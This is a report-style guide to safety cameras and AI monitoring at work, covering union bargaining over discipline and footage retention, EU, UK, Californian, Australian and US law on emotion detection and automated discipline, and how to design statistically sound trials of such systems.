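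Footage retention works best with two time limits, one for clips of events and one for everything else. Coach Canada's system kept everything for 90 days, while Rehn's kept material from alerts indefinitely. Footage without an event has little safety value and can be deleted within days. A clip of an event needs to be kept until any coaching, investigation or grievance is over. Workers should also be able to stop the employer from deleting a clip that might clear them.

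### Discipline

Discipline is usually the hardest term to settle. Employers argue that they can't ignore what they see. If a camera shows a bus driver texting every day and the company does nothing, it is knowingly putting passengers at risk, and after a crash its lawyers would have to explain why it hadn't acted. Innocon could also say that a few drivers' collisions threatened everybody's jobs. And sanctions sometimes work, as they did at the Norwegian metalworking plant that made eye protection compulsory.

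Unions argue that cameras record so many minor faults that a manager could find one to use against almost any worker. Their case is stronger where alerts are often wrong or the schedule leaves no time to follow the rules. Workers may also be less willing to report hazards if they fear how the footage will be used.

The strictest solution is to ban any use of the data for discipline. Teamsters for Democratic Union's *Management is installing new cameras in our trucks* offers a model clause that does this, and suggests that if the employer refuses, the union should ask for a requirement that an eyewitness verify the footage. This requirement stops managers from disciplining people on video alone, even when the video is clear, and makes them go and see how the work is done.

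A weaker solution is to prohibit discipline based only on the software's output. School bus drivers in Toronto won this from Stock Transportation in May 2026, when the company was moving from DriveCam to Samsara. They had voted 98% in favour of striking, and the two sides reached a deal before the strike deadline. Their union, Unifor (2026), says the company cannot discipline drivers based solely on automated alerts, risk scores or AI-generated ratings, and that someone must investigate and review the footage before the company takes any action. The agreement also limits live viewing, access and retention, and bars the company from storing biometric data that would allow facial recognition.

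Unifor's president said this meant that workers "cannot be disciplined by an algorithm". That is right about the algorithm alone, but a manager who watches the clip and agrees with the algorithm's assessment can apparently still discipline the driver.

New York City's *Telematics Alert and Disciplinary Matrix* (2026) takes a different approach, listing which alerts can lead to discipline and which can't. It covers data from devices in city vehicles, not cameras, and many of its rules belong to a pilot programme:

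| Alert | What can follow |
|---|---|
| Speeding by 20 mph or more | A counselling memo, a reprimand or further discipline |
| Speeding by 11 to 19 mph | A warning, or discipline after 50 or more violations a week in at least four weeks |
| No seat belt | A warning, or discipline after alerts on three or more days in a week |
| Speeding by 1 to 10 mph | A notification only |
| Harsh braking, acceleration or cornering | A notification only |

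Keeping harsh braking out of discipline makes sense, because it may be good driving. The definitions also remove some trivial alerts. Speeding by less than 20 mph over the limit counts only if it lasts at least ten seconds, and a seat-belt violation counts only after half a mile. But the threshold for moderate speeding looks too generous. A driver could exceed the limit by 15 mph as many as 49 times a week without facing discipline under this rule.

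The matrix also has a large exception, because it applies only when an alert is the sole trigger for discipline. If a city agency has an independent reason to investigate someone, it can ignore the thresholds and use the data to support its case. Unions that negotiate a similar matrix should ask what counts as an independent reason, and whether an anonymous complaint would be enough.

For most employers, a list like New York's seems better than a complete ban or complete discretion. Most events would lead to nothing more than private coaching. Employers could discipline workers only for a few serious acts that they could easily have avoided, such as texting while driving. Before any discipline, a person would have to watch the clip, hear the worker's explanation and check whether the schedule had made the act hard to avoid.

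### Correcting errors and reviewing the system

Workers also need a way to correct mistakes. In New York, an employee who gets a written counselling memo has ten days to submit a response, which the city attaches to the memo in the employee's file. But the employee can't challenge the memo itself, so a false alert can stay on file with only their denial beside it. A better agreement would let workers see the clip within a few days, while they still remember the journey, and require the employer to delete any false event from the worker's record and score. If the same false alert keeps happening, the employer should have to change the rule that produces it.

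Finally, the two sides need to keep reviewing the system together. In its contract with the Teamsters, UPS acknowledges that there have been problems with its use of technology in the past, and the union can call a meeting about any alleged misuse of it for discipline. That helps only after somebody has noticed a problem. A joint committee that met every few months could look at how many alerts were false, who opened clips and why, how many events led to discipline, and how many led to a repair or a change in the schedule. (In some countries, the law also requires employers to consult workers before they install monitoring.)

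Hydro One's pilot gave the company and the union something to discuss before the cameras went into the whole fleet, though it did not settle their disagreement. The committee should also have to approve later changes. A vendor can add live viewing or a new driver score in a software update, and a company can switch vendors, as Stock Transportation did, so the agreement should keep any new function off until both sides agree to it.

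## Meeting the legal requirements

Few laws ban safety cameras at work outright. Most of the limits apply to particular uses of them, such as detecting emotions or dismissing someone because of a score, and they vary from place to place. A union agreement can usually add to these limits, though in California it can also waive some of them. Several of the rules that matter most have not started yet:

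| Rule | Subject | Start |
|---|---|---|
| US regulation 29 CFR 1904.35 | Retaliation for reporting injuries | August 2016 |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Personal data, including video | 25 May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Inferring workers' emotions | 2 February 2025 |
| California AB 1883 | Inferring emotions, collecting neural data | 1 January 2027 |
| California AB 1331 | Surveillance in bathrooms | 1 January 2027 |
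| California SB 947 | Discipline based on software | 1 July 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Monitoring and evaluating workers | 2 December 2027 |

### Whether the employer may install it

Under the GDPR, an employer in the European Union needs a lawful basis for filming people it can identify. Consent rarely qualifies, because few workers feel free to refuse their boss, so most employers rely on their "legitimate interests" instead. To do so, they must have a genuine purpose, show that nothing less intrusive would achieve it, and weigh it against the workers' interests. They must also collect only the data they need for that purpose and delete it when the purpose ends.

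An employer has to pass these tests for each feature, not just for the system as a whole. At the warehouse's forklift corner, counting near misses with every face blurred should pass easily. Keeping a year of clips under each driver's name would be much harder to defend, since the employer doesn't need names to decide whether to move a walkway.

The French data protection regulator, the CNIL, applied this reasoning to Amazon France Logistique, which runs Amazon's French warehouses, and fined it €32 million in December 2023. The CNIL accepted that a business under such time pressure could use scanners to manage its work, but it objected to Amazon tracking three things: items scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the last, pauses of between one and ten minutes, and pauses of ten minutes or more. It thought such precise measurement could force workers to justify every short break. It also found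 that Amazon did not need to keep every worker's detailed figures for 31 days, because supervisors could help or reassign people using live data and weekly totals.

Amazon called the findings factually incorrect and reserved the right to appeal to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. That court can reduce or cancel a fine, so it is worth checking its decisions before quoting the €32 million figure. The case did not involve safety cameras, but a camera that detects whether someone is at a workstation can produce the same record of pauses.

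Britain kept the GDPR's main principles when it left the EU. In February 2024 its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), ordered Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to record the attendance of more than 2,000 employees. Serco had not shown why ID cards or fobs would not be enough. An employer who wants to use facial recognition at a restricted gate should expect to be asked why cards or fobs would not be enough there.

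The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including those meant to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. The Act allows these systems, but the vendor must manage their risks and test their accuracy, and the employer must have competent people oversee them and keep their automatic logs for at least six months. A camera that scores named drivers almost certainly belongs in this category, but an anonymous count of near misses probably doesn't, because it is used to evaluate a place rather than a person.

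The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for employment systems, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

Under the Act's transitional rule, the duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. An employer who installs a camera system in early 2027 may therefore never have these duties for that version. Workers who want trained oversight or accuracy testing before the duties apply will have to negotiate for them.

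No general US law requires a private employer to show that a camera is necessary, but some states restrict particular kinds of data. Illinois, for example, requires written consent before a company scans the geometry of someone's face, which some driver-facing cameras may do.

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed four laws on automation at work (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). None of them sets a general test of necessity. AB 1331 deals most directly with where an employer may monitor people. It bans surveillance in workplace bathrooms and allows workers to leave monitoring devices outside.

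According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026), the law's exceptions let an employer require workers to keep a badge or personal alarm with them in the bathroom for safety, but only if the device records no sound or video and contains no AI. The employer may also check when someone entered and left, so the law would not stop a manager from counting the minutes a worker spends there, as happened at Amazon.

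SB 951 will seldom affect a decision about cameras. It requires employers to disclose when AI or other automation is a substantial cause of a mass layoff, relocation or closure. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) applies to sites with at least 75 people and defines a mass layoff as at least 50 people laid off within 30 days, so a company that replaced five supervisors with cameras would not have to disclose it.

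In New South Wales, the Workplace Surveillance Act 2005 allows visible cameras if the employer gives notice, but not in toilets, showers or changing rooms. Late in 2025 the state government introduced a bill that treats monitoring as a possible hazard in itself. The bill deals with "digital work systems", meaning algorithms, AI, automation and online platforms. As introduced, it would require businesses to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that allocating work through such a system does not put workers' health and safety at risk. They would have to consider whether it leads to unreasonable workloads, performance targets or surveillance.

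That duty concerns how work is allocated, so it would apply more clearly to Amazon's scanners or a delivery app than to a camera that only counts missing hard hats. In October 2026 Information Age mentioned the bill's introduction but gave no start date. Employers in the state can check its legislation website to see which provisions are in force, since the duty and the bill's union powers may start on different dates.

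The neighbouring state of Victoria may go further. In July its government proposed letting employers collect biometric data only when no less intrusive alternative exists. The Human Technology Institute wants a national requirement that monitoring be "fair and reasonable". Both proposals would bring Australia closer to the European approach, but neither is law.

### Whether it may detect fatigue or emotion

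Article 5 of the AI Act bans the use of AI to infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone it. It covers employers as well as vendors, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. A company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

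The ban doesn't cover fatigue detection, so a fatigue camera doesn't need the safety exception. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, list emotions such as anger, shame and amusement, and exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) take the same position and, according to Biometric Update, treat systems that detect tiredness in professional drivers as lawful. CMS, a law firm, gives the example of pilots.

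Under the guidelines, detecting a smile does not count as emotion recognition, but concluding that the person is happy does. Similarly, a camera may record that a driver's eyes were closed for two seconds, but it may not report that the driver was bored or resentful unless the exception applies. Freshfields, another law firm, notes that the Commission extends the ban to inferring intentions, so a vendor who claims to predict which workers intend to break a rule could also be in breach.

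The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices. It would not cover software that looks for anger in a driver's typed messages, though the GDPR would still apply.

The Commission reads the safety exception narrowly. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), the system must serve solely medical or safety reasons, and general wellbeing does not count. An employer can't use it to detect burnout or depression, even though both can contribute to accidents. The guidelines are not binding, as a Commission official acknowledged in BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*, so a court could read the exception more generously. But the fines are so large that few employers will want to test this in court.

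California's AB 1883 bans employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer workers' emotional states or collect neural data (measurements of nervous system activity). The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) doesn't define an emotional state or mention fatigue. Drowsiness cameras are probably lawful, because sleepiness is not an emotion in ordinary English. The European rule is clearer.

AB 1883 also has a badly written safety clause. It allows an employer to use a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the banned uses. This could mean that any tool used for safety is exempt, even if it infers emotions. But "otherwise" could mean "for any other purpose", in which case a tool used for safety must also avoid the banned inferences.

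The first reading would let an employer escape most of the ban by describing emotion detection as a safety measure. The second would permit only what the law had not banned, which makes the clause almost pointless, and courts prefer to give every clause some effect.

The drafting history doesn't settle the question. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes an early version that allowed safety tools only if their AI did not infer emotion. That supports the narrow reading, but the legislature later removed this clear condition. According to the summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), another version exempted tools outright if they were used to ensure safety. The summary of the final version omits that exemption, which again supports the narrow reading.

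This argument matters mainly for the caps that some mines and trucking companies use to detect fatigue from brain activity, and little for ordinary fatigue cameras. The caps collect neural data, so they are lawful in California only if the safety clause is a real exemption. An employer could avoid this legal risk by using cameras instead, although workers might find a cap less intrusive than being filmed.

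The same summaries show that the legislature dropped limits on facial recognition and on inferences from a person's gait. Those limits might have affected some posture cameras. As passed, the law does not stop an employer from measuring how far someone bends.

### Whether its output may decide discipline

From 1 July 2027, SB 947 will ban California employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. Governor Newsom vetoed a similar bill, SB 7, in 2025 (Crowell & Moring, *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")*, 2026). The new law covers software that uses AI or data analysis to produce a score, classification or recommendation (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). A camera that labels a clip "phone use" fits that description if a manager uses the label in deciding what happens to the driver, but an unlabelled recording probably doesn't.

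If the employer relies "primarily" on the software, a reviewer must corroborate its output before the decision. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The worker must get a separate written notice with the decision, stating that the employer relied primarily on software, that a person reviewed and corroborated the output, and whom the worker can contact about it.

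The requirement that a reviewer corroborate the software's output protects workers against software errors more than against unfair blame. The reviewer may use the same data that produced the output, so a manager can watch a video clip, see the worker lifting a heavy box alone, and approve the warning. The law lists witness interviews as possible supporting information but does not require anyone to hear the worker's explanation.

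The worker also has no right to the clip. The employer must provide, on request, a "meaningful, objective description" of the worker's data. According to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), earlier versions of the bill would have given workers a copy of the most recent 12 months of that data and the right to sue for damages. The final law leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

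The law doesn't define "primarily", which could have made it easy to evade. But once an investigator shows that the employer used the software in a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove either that it did not primarily rely on the software or that it followed the rules. A manager who wants to argue that the alert was a minor factor will need records of the other factors, written at the time.

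The basic penalty is $500 per violation. Suppose a company issues 40 written warnings without corroborating any of them or sending any notices. If each omission counts as a separate violation, the penalty is:

40 × 2 × $500 = $40,000

A court can also award punitive damages and legal fees, but a large company might still find it cheaper to pay $500 than to do a proper review. The California Chamber of Commerce nevertheless opposed both SB 947 and SB 951 because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

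A delivery company may still be covered by the law if it leaves discipline to a subcontractor. The law's definition of "employer" includes anyone who indirectly controls a person's working conditions, so a retailer that requires its subcontractors' drivers to work under its cameras might count. But during drafting the legislature replaced "worker" with "employee" and removed most references to "deactivation", the term for shutting a person out of an app, so self-employed drivers are less likely to be protected.

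A union contract can waive SB 947 only if it does so explicitly, covers pay and conditions, and provides protection from algorithmic management. A union could therefore trade the statutory notice for something more useful, such as the right to see the clip within three days.

The EU's GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects, as a dismissal does. In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding how to treat someone. By the same reasoning, a manager who dismisses every driver with a score below 60 may be letting the software decide, even if the manager signs each dismissal letter.

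When the AI Act's high-risk duties start, workers will also have a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affects them. The right applies even if the employer did not rely solely or primarily on the software.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened Britain's version of the rule on automated decisions. Employers may let software make more of these decisions, provided the worker can learn about the decision, contest it and have a person intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information.

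Australia has no national equivalent of SB 947. A worker who qualifies can challenge an unfair dismissal at the Fair Work Commission, which considers whether there was a valid reason and whether the worker had a chance to respond. The second question gives workers a ground for challenge that SB 947 doesn't, because a video clip may show a valid reason for dismissal without showing that the employer gave the worker that chance. Workers who object to the monitoring itself have fewer options, and the Human Technology Institute wants the commission to hear those complaints too.

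### Telling and consulting workers

Secret monitoring is the easiest mistake to avoid. The GDPR requires European and British employers to tell workers what data they collect, why, who receives it and how long they keep it. A sign saying "CCTV in operation" is not enough for a system that scores drivers and sends clips to a vendor.

From December 2027 the AI Act will also require employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. This duty is weaker than the duty to consult, which comes mostly from older law. The EU's 1989 framework directive on health and safety requires employers to consult workers on how new technology will affect their safety and health. Marciniak points out that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also covers information, consultation and collective bargaining, but that not every decision by a private employer gives rise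 to a claim under it.

National law can give workers much more power. In Germany, a works council, which employees elect to represent them, has a right of co-determination over technical devices that monitor behaviour or performance, so the employer needs the council's agreement or a decision from a conciliation board. The courts apply this right to any device capable of monitoring people, even if the employer promises not to use it that way.

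The ICO's October 2023 guidance on monitoring workers sets out how British data protection law applies to such monitoring. The ICO expects employers to assess the impact on workers before starting any monitoring that is likely to be high-risk, and to seek the views of workers or their representatives unless they have a good reason not to. The guidance is not a statute, and it predates the 2025 Act, so employers should look for a newer version. British safety law separately requires employers to consult union safety representatives in good time about the consequences of new technology.

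New South Wales has the most specific notice rules. The 2005 Act requires written notice at least 14 days before surveillance starts, unless the worker agrees to less. The notice must describe the kind of surveillance, how the employer will carry it out, when it will start, and whether it will be continuous. Cameras must be visible, with signs at the entrances. If a software update adds a driver score to an existing system, the employer would probably need to give fresh notice, because the old notice described a different kind of monitoring.

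The state's work health and safety law adds a duty to consult workers about changes that may affect their safety. Union officials who hold an entry permit can already enter a workplace to look into a suspected breach of that law. As introduced, the digital work systems bill would also let them require reasonable help to inspect the software. This could help in a dispute over thresholds or access rights, since the union could check the settings as well as the written policy. Employers will worry about confidential data, and a vendor may object to showing how its product works.

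US federal law does not generally require private-sector employers to tell workers about cameras. If the workers have a union, the employer may have to bargain with it before using them. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces federal labour law, decided in 1997 that Colgate-Palmolive should have bargained with its workers' union over hidden cameras.

None of California's four new laws requires notice before monitoring begins, and workers receive the notice required by SB 947 at the same time as the punishment. But SB 947 leaves in place separate rules from the state's privacy regulator. From 1 January 2027, these rules require businesses covered by the state privacy act to tell people before using technology that replaces, or largely replaces, human judgement in decisions such as dismissal.

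The coalition behind *Bossware Comes to California* considers the four laws insufficient. According to Lansing, it wants workers to have the right to know when and how employers use such systems, to correct their data, and to appeal decisions. The new laws allow cities and counties to pass stronger ones, and the coalition is working on local rules in four regions of the state. An employer with several sites in California may eventually face different rules at each.

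### Whether the law protects injury reports

Under 29 CFR 1904.35, an American employer may not dismiss or "in any manner discriminate against" an employee for reporting a work-related injury or illness. The employer's reporting procedure also must not discourage a reasonable employee from reporting accurately. The regulator, OSHA, can cite an employer under this rule even if no worker complains. Under the older law against retaliation, a worker must complain within 30 days.

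OSHA's position on bonuses for low injury rates has changed with the administration. In a March 2012 memorandum, it warned that such schemes could be unlawful retaliation if they gave workers a reason not to report injuries. When it issued the current rule in 2016, it treated withholding a bonus because of a reported injury as a likely violation. In October 2018 it softened this position, saying that most incentive schemes were lawful and that it would not cite an employer for withholding a prize if the employer had taken adequate precautions.

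If the prize is large, telling workers that they may report injuries might not be enough. OSHA's examples of precautions include rewarding workers who identify hazards, training all workers in their right to report, and checking whether they are willing to report. The 2018 memorandum interprets the rule without amending it, so a later administration could return to the stricter view. As the GAO found, there is little evidence that bonuses suppress reports, and OSHA has changed its position more because of policy than because of new studies.

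A bonus for few camera events differs from a bonus for few injuries, because a worker can report an injury and still have a clean event log. But if the score used for the bonus also deducts points for a reported injury, the scheme raises the same concern as an injury-free bonus. Employers should check what the score includes, because vendors often combine collisions and unsafe acts into one figure.

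Discipline after an injury is the bigger risk with cameras. An employer may enforce a genuine safety rule against someone who got hurt. In deciding whether the rule was just an excuse, OSHA looks at whether the employer also enforces it when nobody is injured. The event log makes this easy to test. Suppose a warehouse's cameras record 300 cases of people lifting heavy boxes alone in a year, and six of those workers report an injury. Managers discipline five of the six, but only three of the other 294:

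- Reported an injury: 5 ÷ 6 ≈ 83%
- Did not report one: 3 ÷ 294 ≈ 1%

The company would struggle to explain this gap as ordinary enforcement of its lifting rule. Managers could create the gap unintentionally by searching the footage whenever someone reports an injury. An employer should therefore set the consequences for each violation before it knows who was hurt.

SB 947 may give Californians some further protection. It bans employers from using an automated system to predict that a worker will exercise a legal right and then acting against that worker. An employer would probably break this rule if it used software to identify people likely to file injury claims so that a manager could drop them from the rota.

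British law protects employees in certain circumstances from dismissal or other detriment for raising health and safety concerns, and New South Wales bans discrimination against workers who raise them. Both laws could apply if a manager uses an unrelated fault found on video to punish someone for raising a concern, though neither was written with cameras in mind. In the EU, the details depend largely on national law.

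### A camera for drowsy delivery drivers

Suppose a parcel company fits its vans with driver-facing cameras, and one driver's eyes stay closed for two seconds. An alarm sounds, and the system sends the depot manager a ten-second clip with the driver's name. The dashboard adds the event to the driver's monthly total.

In the EU, the company may detect the drowsiness, because fatigue is not an emotion. The clip is harder to justify under the GDPR, because the alarm has already woken the driver and the clip must therefore serve some other purpose. Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 requires new vans registered since July 2024 to have a drowsiness warning system that deletes its data immediately after processing and never makes them available to third parties. This rule binds vehicle manufacturers and does not ban an employer's separate camera, but it shows that a warning system can work without sending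 anything to a manager.

The company could reply that the manager needs to know so that someone can relieve the driver. That is a good reason to send a message that the driver of van 12 needs a break, but the message doesn't need to include video. If the manager wants to check for false alarms, a few seconds of footage could be available for a day. Changing the rota requires only totals by shift and start time.

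The monthly totals by name are the hardest part to justify. They could also reveal something about a driver's health, because repeated drowsiness may come from sleep apnoea or medication. The GDPR has stricter rules for health data, so a company that uses the totals to guess at a medical condition would need a much stronger justification. A British employer faces essentially the same legal tests and should include these alternatives in its impact assessment.

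If the driver works through an app, the EU's Platform Work Directive may apply too. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It bans platforms from processing personal data about a worker's emotional or psychological state and, unlike the AI Act, makes no exception for safety. Fatigue probably counts as a physical state under this directive too, but a "stress score" would be much more likely to fall under the ban.

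In California, the company is probably allowed to record and send the clip. Until July 2027, SB 947 does not limit what the company does next. From then on, the manager can discipline the driver after watching the clip to confirm the alert, provided the driver gets the notice. In Illinois, the company may first need the driver's written consent.

In the United States, 49 CFR 392.3 prohibits a trucking company from letting someone drive while fatigue impairs their alertness, or is likely to. The rule mostly covers vehicles over 10,000 pounds, so it may not cover small vans. Where it applies, the clip is evidence that the company knew about the driver's fatigue. A manager who opens it at nine o'clock, after the driver has worked for three more hours, may have made the company's legal position worse. Federal law also protects drivers of these larger vehicles who refuse to work because they are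 too tired to drive legally.

In New South Wales, the company must give 14 days' notice and consult the drivers. It also has a general duty to control the risk from fatigue. Installing a camera does not fulfil that duty if the roster leaves drivers six hours between shifts.

| | Alarm in the cab | Named clip to the manager | Warning letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Lawful | Only if necessary and proportionate | Software may not decide alone, with limited exceptions |
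| UK | Lawful | Only if necessary and proportionate | Automated decisions need safeguards |
| California | Probably lawful | Probably lawful | A person must corroborate the output from July 2027 |
| New South Wales | Lawful with notice | Lawful with notice | Ordinary dismissal law applies |

Calling the monitoring a safety programme gives employers less legal help than they might hope. In Europe, safety is a legitimate purpose that helps a company justify having a camera, but it doesn't establish that the manager needs the worker's name or monthly total. Canadian arbitrators similarly accepted safety alerts on Coach Canada's buses but rejected live viewing. SB 947 has no safety exception, so a warning for drowsiness needs the same corroboration as a warning for slow work.

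The stated purpose matters most if the vendor adds a feature that detects anger, on the theory that angry drivers crash more. In the EU, the company could argue that the safety exception covers the feature, provided it uses it only for safety. That argument would fail if the anger scores also went to human resources for performance reviews. In California, the feature's legality would depend on how a court reads AB 1883's unclear clause. HR Dive says the law permits surveillance tools for safety, which is true of tools in general but doesn't settle whether they may infer emotion.

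The company would face fewer legal questions if the first alarm sounded only in the cab and a second alarm also sent the depot a message without video. It could then keep video clips linked to a driver's name for crashes and for drivers who ask for one.

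## Running a trial and auditing the system

A camera system can be lawful and acceptable to the union without preventing any injuries. An employer won't learn whether it prevents injuries by trying it at one site for three months and looking at the dashboard. NIOSH's *Guide to Evaluating the Effectiveness of Strategies for Preventing Work Injuries* (2001) encourages employers, where they can, to run an experiment that measures injuries. NIOSH's shorter guide, *Does It Really Work?* (2004), notes that most safety changes happen by trial and error or in stages, so it helps to know how well each stage worked.

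Suppose a company runs a chain of warehouses with 500 full-time workers each. Most of the warehouses have a corner where forklifts cross a walkway, and a vendor has offered the company cameras for every site.

### Naming the hazard and the rival control

The company should first write down the hazard it wants to reduce, such as forklifts hitting people on foot. "Unsafe behaviour" is too vague, because almost any change in the event log could count as a success. EU-OSHA says that deciding which events to capture, and how, is one of the main barriers to using these systems well, and smaller firms may lack the specialists to do it. Workers who walk through the area every day can help, since they know where the close calls happen.

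Next, the company should name the safety measure it would spend the money on if it didn't buy cameras. Here that might be a barrier and new delivery times. A trial that compares cameras with doing nothing makes them look more useful than they are, because even a mediocre measure may beat nothing. If the barrier is cheap, every warehouse should get one first, and the trial can then test what cameras add.

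Workers need to hear about the trial at this stage. EU-OSHA recommends explaining the system's purpose, setting up a way for management and workers to discuss it, and involving unions and worker representatives in making sure that the employer uses it as intended. The Irish vendor in its case study also shows workers what the system produces. The vendor says workers accept the cameras once they understand that the purpose is to prevent accidents, though their acceptance will last only while that remains the purpose.

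### Fixing the outcomes before installation

The company should choose one main outcome before it installs anything. If it measures ten unrelated outcomes and the cameras affect none of them, the chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

A vendor can nearly always find something that improved, so the written plan should name the main outcome, the date of the final analysis and the result that would justify keeping the cameras. It should separately list possible harms, such as discipline, faster work and stress. The worker representatives should get a dated copy.

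Tuncel and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of behaviour-based safety, all of which found fewer injuries, and made similar recommendations for later research. According to the Centre for Reviews and Dissemination, they wanted researchers to assess the workplace's needs, calculate the sample size, assign the programme at random, use a comparable control group, and check that the outcome measures are valid. They also asked for participation rates, which for a camera system would include the share of planned coaching sessions that took place.

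### How many workers a trial needs

American warehouses recorded 4.5 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in 2025, nearly all of them injuries, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Warehousing and Storage*. At that rate, a warehouse with 500 workers would average 22.5 a year, and a true 20% fall would reduce that to 18.

Chance can easily produce such a fall or hide a real one. If the risk stayed the same, the warehouse would still record 18 or fewer injuries about one year in five. If the cameras cut the risk by 20%, the warehouse would still record at least as many injuries as the year before about one time in four.

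The number of workers needed to detect a given fall comes from a standard formula. Medical researchers used it, for example, to plan a trial of water treatment in Ethiopia, *Effect of household water treatment with chlorine on diarrhea among children*:

worker-years in each group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁ + r₂) ÷ (r₁ − r₂)²

Here r₁ is the yearly injury rate per worker without the cameras and r₂ is the rate with them. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size. For a fall from 4.5 to 3.6 per 100 workers:

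7.84 × (0.045 + 0.036) ÷ (0.045 − 0.036)² = 7,840

The company would need 7,840 worker-years with the cameras and another 7,840 without them, or about 16 warehouses in each group for a year. A single warehouse would need nearly 16 years without cameras followed by 16 years with them, and it would change greatly over that time.

The answer depends heavily on the size of the effect:

| True fall in injuries | Worker-years in each group | 500-person warehouses, for one year |
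|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33,100 | 66 |
| 20% | 7,840 | 16 |
| 30% | 3,290 | 7 |
| 50% | 1,050 | 2 |
| 77% | 360 | 1 |

These figures are too low for a real trial, because they treat warehouses as identical apart from chance. In practice some have older racking or worse managers. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give a formula that allows for this when a trial assigns whole sites:

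sites in each group = 1 + 7.84 × [(r₁ + r₂) ÷ y + k²(r₁² + r₂²)] ÷ (r₁ − r₂)²

Here y is the number of worker-years at each site, and k measures how much the true rates differ between sites. If the average rate is 4.5, a k of 0.25 means that most warehouses have true rates between about 2.25 and 6.75. With that k and one year of follow-up, the formula gives 37 warehouses per group, or 37,000 workers altogether. Two years of follow-up would reduce the number to 29 warehouses per group. A trial of any length would need at least 22 per group, because extra time reduces the effect of chance but not the differences between sites.

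A company with many sites can estimate k from its old injury logs, after subtracting the variation due to chance. Rutterford and colleagues note that adjusting for each site's earlier results is arguably the best way to reduce unexplained differences between sites, so a trial that also uses the logs to adjust for several years of past injuries can include fewer warehouses.

Few employers are this large. About 1.84 million people work in American warehousing at around 24,000 private sites, an average of 77 per site. A warehouse of that size would have three or four recordable injuries in a typical year.

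### Matching the injury to the hazard

A trial needs far fewer workers if it counts only the injuries the cameras could prevent, because other injuries, such as strained backs, add noise. Suppose forklifts cause one in ten of the injuries at these warehouses and the cameras prevent half of those. Total injuries would then fall by only 5%, and detecting that would take about 136,000 worker-years in each group, before allowing for differences between sites. Detecting the halving of forklift injuries would take about 10,500.

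The company should still report total injuries, in case the cameras have shifted the risk elsewhere. It should also decide in advance what counts as a forklift injury, for example whether to count an injury to a worker who trips while jumping out of the way.

Serious injuries matter more than minor ones but are harder to study because they are rarer. In 2025, only 1.4 of the 4.5 cases per 100 workers led to days away from work. A trial would need 25,200 worker-years in each group to detect a 20% fall in these cases. Deaths are too rare for any employer's trial to measure an effect on them. American warehousing had 32 deaths in 2024, a rate at which a 500-person warehouse would average about one per century.

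### What recordable rates can measure

The strongest criticism of the recordable injury rate, usually called the total recordable incident rate (TRIR) in the United States, is *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020). The team of academics and managers from the construction and energy industries analysed 15 years of monthly figures from ten construction organisations. They concluded that 96–98% of the variation in the rate was random, and that a company needed at least 100 months of data before its past rate could reasonably predict its future one. Hallowell and some of the others had previously used the rate in research to judge which safety practices worked.

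Their paper gives the dataset as 3.26 trillion hours of work, which can't be right, because the ten organisations would have needed about 109 million full-time workers throughout the 15 years. The true figure was probably 3.26 billion. The error doesn't affect the paper's table of confidence intervals, which depends only on the number of injuries and hours.

That table is useful for a warehouse with 500 workers, since they work about a million hours a year. With 25 injuries, the warehouse has a rate of 5.0 and a 95% interval of 3.39 to 7.38. If it has 20 injuries the next year, the rate falls 20% to 4.0, with an interval of 2.59 to 6.18. The intervals overlap so much that the warehouse may be no safer.

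Hallowell and colleagues advise employers never to use the rate to measure the effect of safety measures. This is good advice for one company watching its own rate, but it is too strong for a randomised trial with thousands of workers, which is designed to separate an effect from random variation. "Random" here means that last month's rate tells a manager very little about the next month's, not that injuries have no causes.

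They also found no association between the recordable rate and deaths. But *Safety Metrics*, from the British safety magazine SHP, cites NIOSH research on mining that used a very large dataset and found that traditional injury measures can predict future fatal events. Deaths are so rare that ten organisations might be too few to reveal a link, and mining may differ from construction.

### Choosing sites and staggering the rollout

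Workers on the same floor share supervisors, aisles and forklifts, so the trial should usually assign whole warehouses rather than individuals. The comparison warehouses should do similar work and have similar past injury rates. Managers shouldn't volunteer their own sites, because those who volunteer may already be improving safety in other ways.

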